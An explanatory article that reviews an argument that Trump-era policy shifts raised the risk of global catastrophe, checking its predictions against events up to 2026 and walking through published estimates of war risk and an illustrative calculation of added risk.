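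Belfield considered but rejected the opposite possibility, that Trump was a dealmaker who would get on better with Russia and China. On this view, if Trump cared less about human rights and let both countries dominate their regions, they would have less to fight the United States about. Belfield's reasons for rejecting it were that Trump had a history of breaking deals and that territorial concessions embolden expansionist dictatorships. The second reason is convincing if Russia and China are mainly ambitious, but much less so if they mainly fear the United States.

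### What the commenters said

Readers of the post reasonably objected that the alternative, Hillary Clinton, was more hostile to Russia and favoured a no-fly zone in Syria. One pointed out that the risk depends on how likely a president is to get into a nuclear crisis as well as how they would behave in one. Suppose Clinton had a 10 per cent chance of a crisis with Russia and a 1 per cent chance that it would lead to nuclear war, while Trump's chances were 4 and 2 per cent. The total risk would be 0.1 per cent under Clinton and 0.08 per cent under Trump, even though a crisis would be twice as likely to lead to war under Trump. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but Belfield's argument needed a comparison of this kind.

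Another commenter cited a 1996 study by the political scientist Katherine Barbieri, which found that countries that trade with each other are no less likely to fight, and sometimes more likely. Belfield replied that her data covered 1870 to 1938, whereas he was writing about the period after 1945.

In a 2018 talk on great-power conflict, Brian Tse described a theory that may explain the mixed evidence. Leaders who expect trade to continue have a reason to keep the peace, but leaders who fear losing it may prefer to fight now rather than submit later. If so, a sudden trade war could make countries that depend on each other more likely to fight than if they had never traded much. That would support Belfield's worry about Trump's tariffs on China even if trade does not generally prevent war.

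A third objection was that weaker international institutions reduce the risk of a worldwide totalitarian government, which nobody could escape by moving abroad. Others replied that the world is far from having any global government. Tse accepts that stronger global governance could raise the risk of permanent tyranny, but thinks the world may need such governance to control synthetic biology, the design of new organisms. The objection matters very little for the policy shifts since 2016, because the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization have almost no power over their members.

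### Belfield's predictions ten years later

| What Belfield expected or feared | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump leaves the Paris Agreement, which might collapse | He left twice, but almost every other country stayed |
| Trump scraps the Iran deal, Iran moves towards a bomb and the United States may attack | He left in 2018, Iran enriched uranium to near weapons-grade, and the United States attacked in 2025 and 2026 |
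| A trade war with China | It began in 2018 |
| Allies in Asia or the Middle East seek nuclear weapons | They discuss it more openly, but none is known to have started building them |
| Trump uses nuclear weapons or develops biological ones | He has not used nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence of a biological weapons programme |
| Marine Le Pen wins the French presidency and the EU may break up | She lost in 2017 and 2022, and the EU survived |
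| A small risk that Trump undermines American democracy | He tried to overturn his 2020 election defeat, but left office |

Belfield was mostly right about what Trump would do, which was easier to predict because Trump had promised much of it. He was less reliable about how other countries would respond, though his prediction about Iran was very good.

The pandemic is harder to judge. Trump announced in 2020 that the United States would leave the WHO, which fits Belfield's fear of weaker cooperation. But Belfield had criticised Trump for exaggerating the danger of Ebola, whereas in early 2020 Trump played down COVID-19. His administration also funded much of the vaccine work. Several vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, according to Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* (2024).

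The dealmaker theory has not done well either. Trump held friendly summits with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in 2026, but their joint declaration in Shenzhen limited no weapons. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine under Joe Biden, as Trump's defenders can point out, but Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine throughout Trump's first term.

Nuclear risk can grow a lot for reasons that have little to do with who is US president. Ord gives three reasons why it had risen by 2024: the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of New START, and a collapse in funding for independent work on arms reduction. Putin decided to invade, New START could not be extended again under any US president, and the funding collapsed after the MacArthur Foundation, a private American charity that had provided about 45 per cent of it, chose to withdraw.

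The absence of a catastrophe since 2016 is almost no evidence of whether Belfield was right. If the normal risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years is 99 per cent. If Trump had doubled the risk for the whole decade, that chance would still have been 98 per cent.

Trump's second term has revived these concerns. APLN's *How to Manage Existential Risk in the Age of Trump* (2025) warns again that allies may seek nuclear weapons. It also criticises the administration for firing a sixth of the staff of the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, then reversing the decision days later. Mistakes like this could make an accident more likely even if no other country reacted. On the danger to democracy, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that watches for signs of global catastrophe, estimated in 2025 a 3.3 per cent chance that Trump would still be the de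 facto president on 21 January 2029, the day after his term ends, with individual estimates ranging from 0.5 to 20 per cent.

### Risk factors

A risk factor makes other disasters more likely, whether or not it is a disaster itself. Tse compares great-power conflict to tobacco, which can kill people in many ways. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* uses the term for anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. An existential catastrophe is much worse than a global catastrophe, which humanity could recover from.

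The philosopher Toby Ord measures a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall if the factor disappeared. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. He guessed that removing the threat of great-power war would cut this by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points. His guess includes harm from the threat even if no war occurs, because countries facing it are more likely to build weapons and less likely to cooperate.

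The shares of the risk attributed to different factors can add up to more than 100 per cent. If a nuclear war would start only when a false alarm happened during a crisis, preventing either the false alarm or the crisis would prevent the war. Each factor would then account for the whole risk.

A president's policy affects the total existential risk partly by changing the threat of war. On Ord's figures, a policy that raised this threat by half would raise the total risk by 5 per cent, and one that tripled the threat would raise the total by 20 per cent. The effect on the risk of a global catastrophe could be larger, because war probably accounts for a bigger share of that risk. Ord thinks the greatest existential risks come from AI and engineered pandemics.

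### Estimates of the danger from war

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* estimates a 0.05 to 2 per cent chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe this century, starting from two very different calculations of extinction risk.

The higher estimate uses political scientist Bear Braumoeller's statistical model of wars since 1816. Most wars are fairly small but a few are enormous, and the model implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of growing large enough to kill everyone. If there are 50 wars in a century, the chance that at least one grows that large is about 1.5 per cent. But this requires extrapolating to a war more than 100 times larger than the Second World War, and governments would have a very strong reason to stop fighting before then. On the other hand, the data leave out civilian deaths and include many wars fought with cannons and horses, so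 they may understate how deadly a modern war could be.

The lower calculation adds up the risks from different weapons. 80,000 Hours assumes that nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war each contribute about 0.005 per cent, for a total of 0.025 per cent. Only the nuclear figure comes from an earlier estimate, and the other four are guesses set to the same value.

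80,000 Hours estimates a 0.025 to 1 per cent chance of an extinction-level war this century. It doubles this range to include wars that humanity survives but that permanently make its future worse, for instance by leaving a dictatorship in control of the world. It also guesses that a war killing 800 million people is about three times as likely as one killing everybody, which implies a 0.075 to 3 per cent chance of a war large enough to count as a global catastrophe.

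*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022), a forum post that grew out of the Founders Pledge report, gives higher figures. It leaves out the effects of tension without war because their size is too uncertain. Those effects are central to Belfield's argument.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, on the risk of nuclear war. The experts' median estimate was five times the superforecasters', according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024). Experts know more about how a nuclear war could start, but people who fear one may be more likely to become experts. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about shorter periods and more common events.

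| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | War directly causes an existential catastrophe | This century | 0.05–2% |
| poppinfresh | Great-power war causes an existential catastrophe | Before 2100 | 1–2% |
| poppinfresh | A great-power war kills more people than the Second World War | Before 2100 | 10% |
| 2015 expert poll cited by Tse | A nuclear great-power war kills at least 80 million | 20 years | 5% |
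| Experts in the 2024 study | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | Before 2045 | 5% |
| Superforecasters in the 2024 study | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | Before 2045 | 1% |

Both groups of experts answered 5 per cent, although the death threshold in one question was eight times as high as in the other. This may be because different people answered at different times, but the experts may also have used 5 per cent to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about". If so, these surveys are too crude to detect the effect of one president.

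### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the risk of a global catastrophe from all causes is normally 0.1 per cent a year, and a president raises it by a fifth, to 0.12 per cent, for four years. This adds about 0.08 percentage points of risk in total. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the added risk amounts to an average of 640,000 additional deaths across all possible outcomes, including the very likely one in which no catastrophe happens.

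Some of the damage may last after the president leaves. The total extra risk is roughly

r × (m − 1) × (T + kL)

where r is the normal yearly risk, m the multiplier (1.2 in this example) and T the number of years in office. After that, a share k of the yearly increase remains for another L years. With r at 0.1 per cent and T at four years, the results in percentage points are:

| Effect on the yearly risk | No lasting effect | Half the effect lasts another 20 years |
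|---|---|---|
| Falls by a tenth | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Rises by a twentieth | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Rises by a fifth | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Doubles | 0.4 | 1.4 |

In this example, lasting damage makes the effect three and a half times as large. Such damage could come from a broken treaty, a new nuclear arsenal or a loss of trust. O'Hanlon, in *A vision and policy agenda for a safer world* (2025), warns that America's internal divisions may cast doubt on its willingness to lead even after Trump. But a later president can repair some of the damage, as Biden did by rejoining the Paris Agreement, so the effect might fade much faster.

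The starting risk matters just as much. If it is 0.01 per cent a year, every number in the table would be a tenth as large. The estimates above are compatible with both that figure and the one used in the table, especially since most of them cover only war.

We can't determine from any historical case how much a policy shift multiplies the risk. Even if we knew the normal risk was exactly 0.1 per cent a year, we would need about 100,000 years at the higher level to detect an increase of a fifth with reasonable confidence. Over that time we would expect 120 catastrophes instead of 100, a difference just large enough to distinguish from chance.

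Individual cases provide evidence about the intermediate steps between a policy shift and a catastrophe. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran enriched after the United States left the nuclear agreement, but not how much this changed the chance of a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. Confrontations that follow arms races end in war more often than other confrontations, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the weapons.

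Even the direction of the effect can be uncertain. poppinfresh suggests that tension between countries might reduce some risks, because governments at odds with each other are less likely to all make the same mistake and may invest more in defences. These benefits seem unlikely to outweigh a greater danger of nuclear war, but they could matter more for pandemics.

Changes in forecasts do not show how much a policy shift changed the risk either, because people may revise an estimate after learning more about a danger that has not changed. In an example Ord gives, climate researchers narrowed the range of warming they considered likely if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made extreme warming look less likely, although the climate had not become less sensitive. Similarly, a forecaster who becomes more worried after an election may have noticed how few restraints there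 are on any president's power to launch nuclear weapons.

The multiplier also depends on who would otherwise have been president. Hugh White argues that American leadership in Asia is ending whoever holds office. If he is right, the choice of president could make little difference to the risk from that retreat, even though the retreat could be very dangerous.
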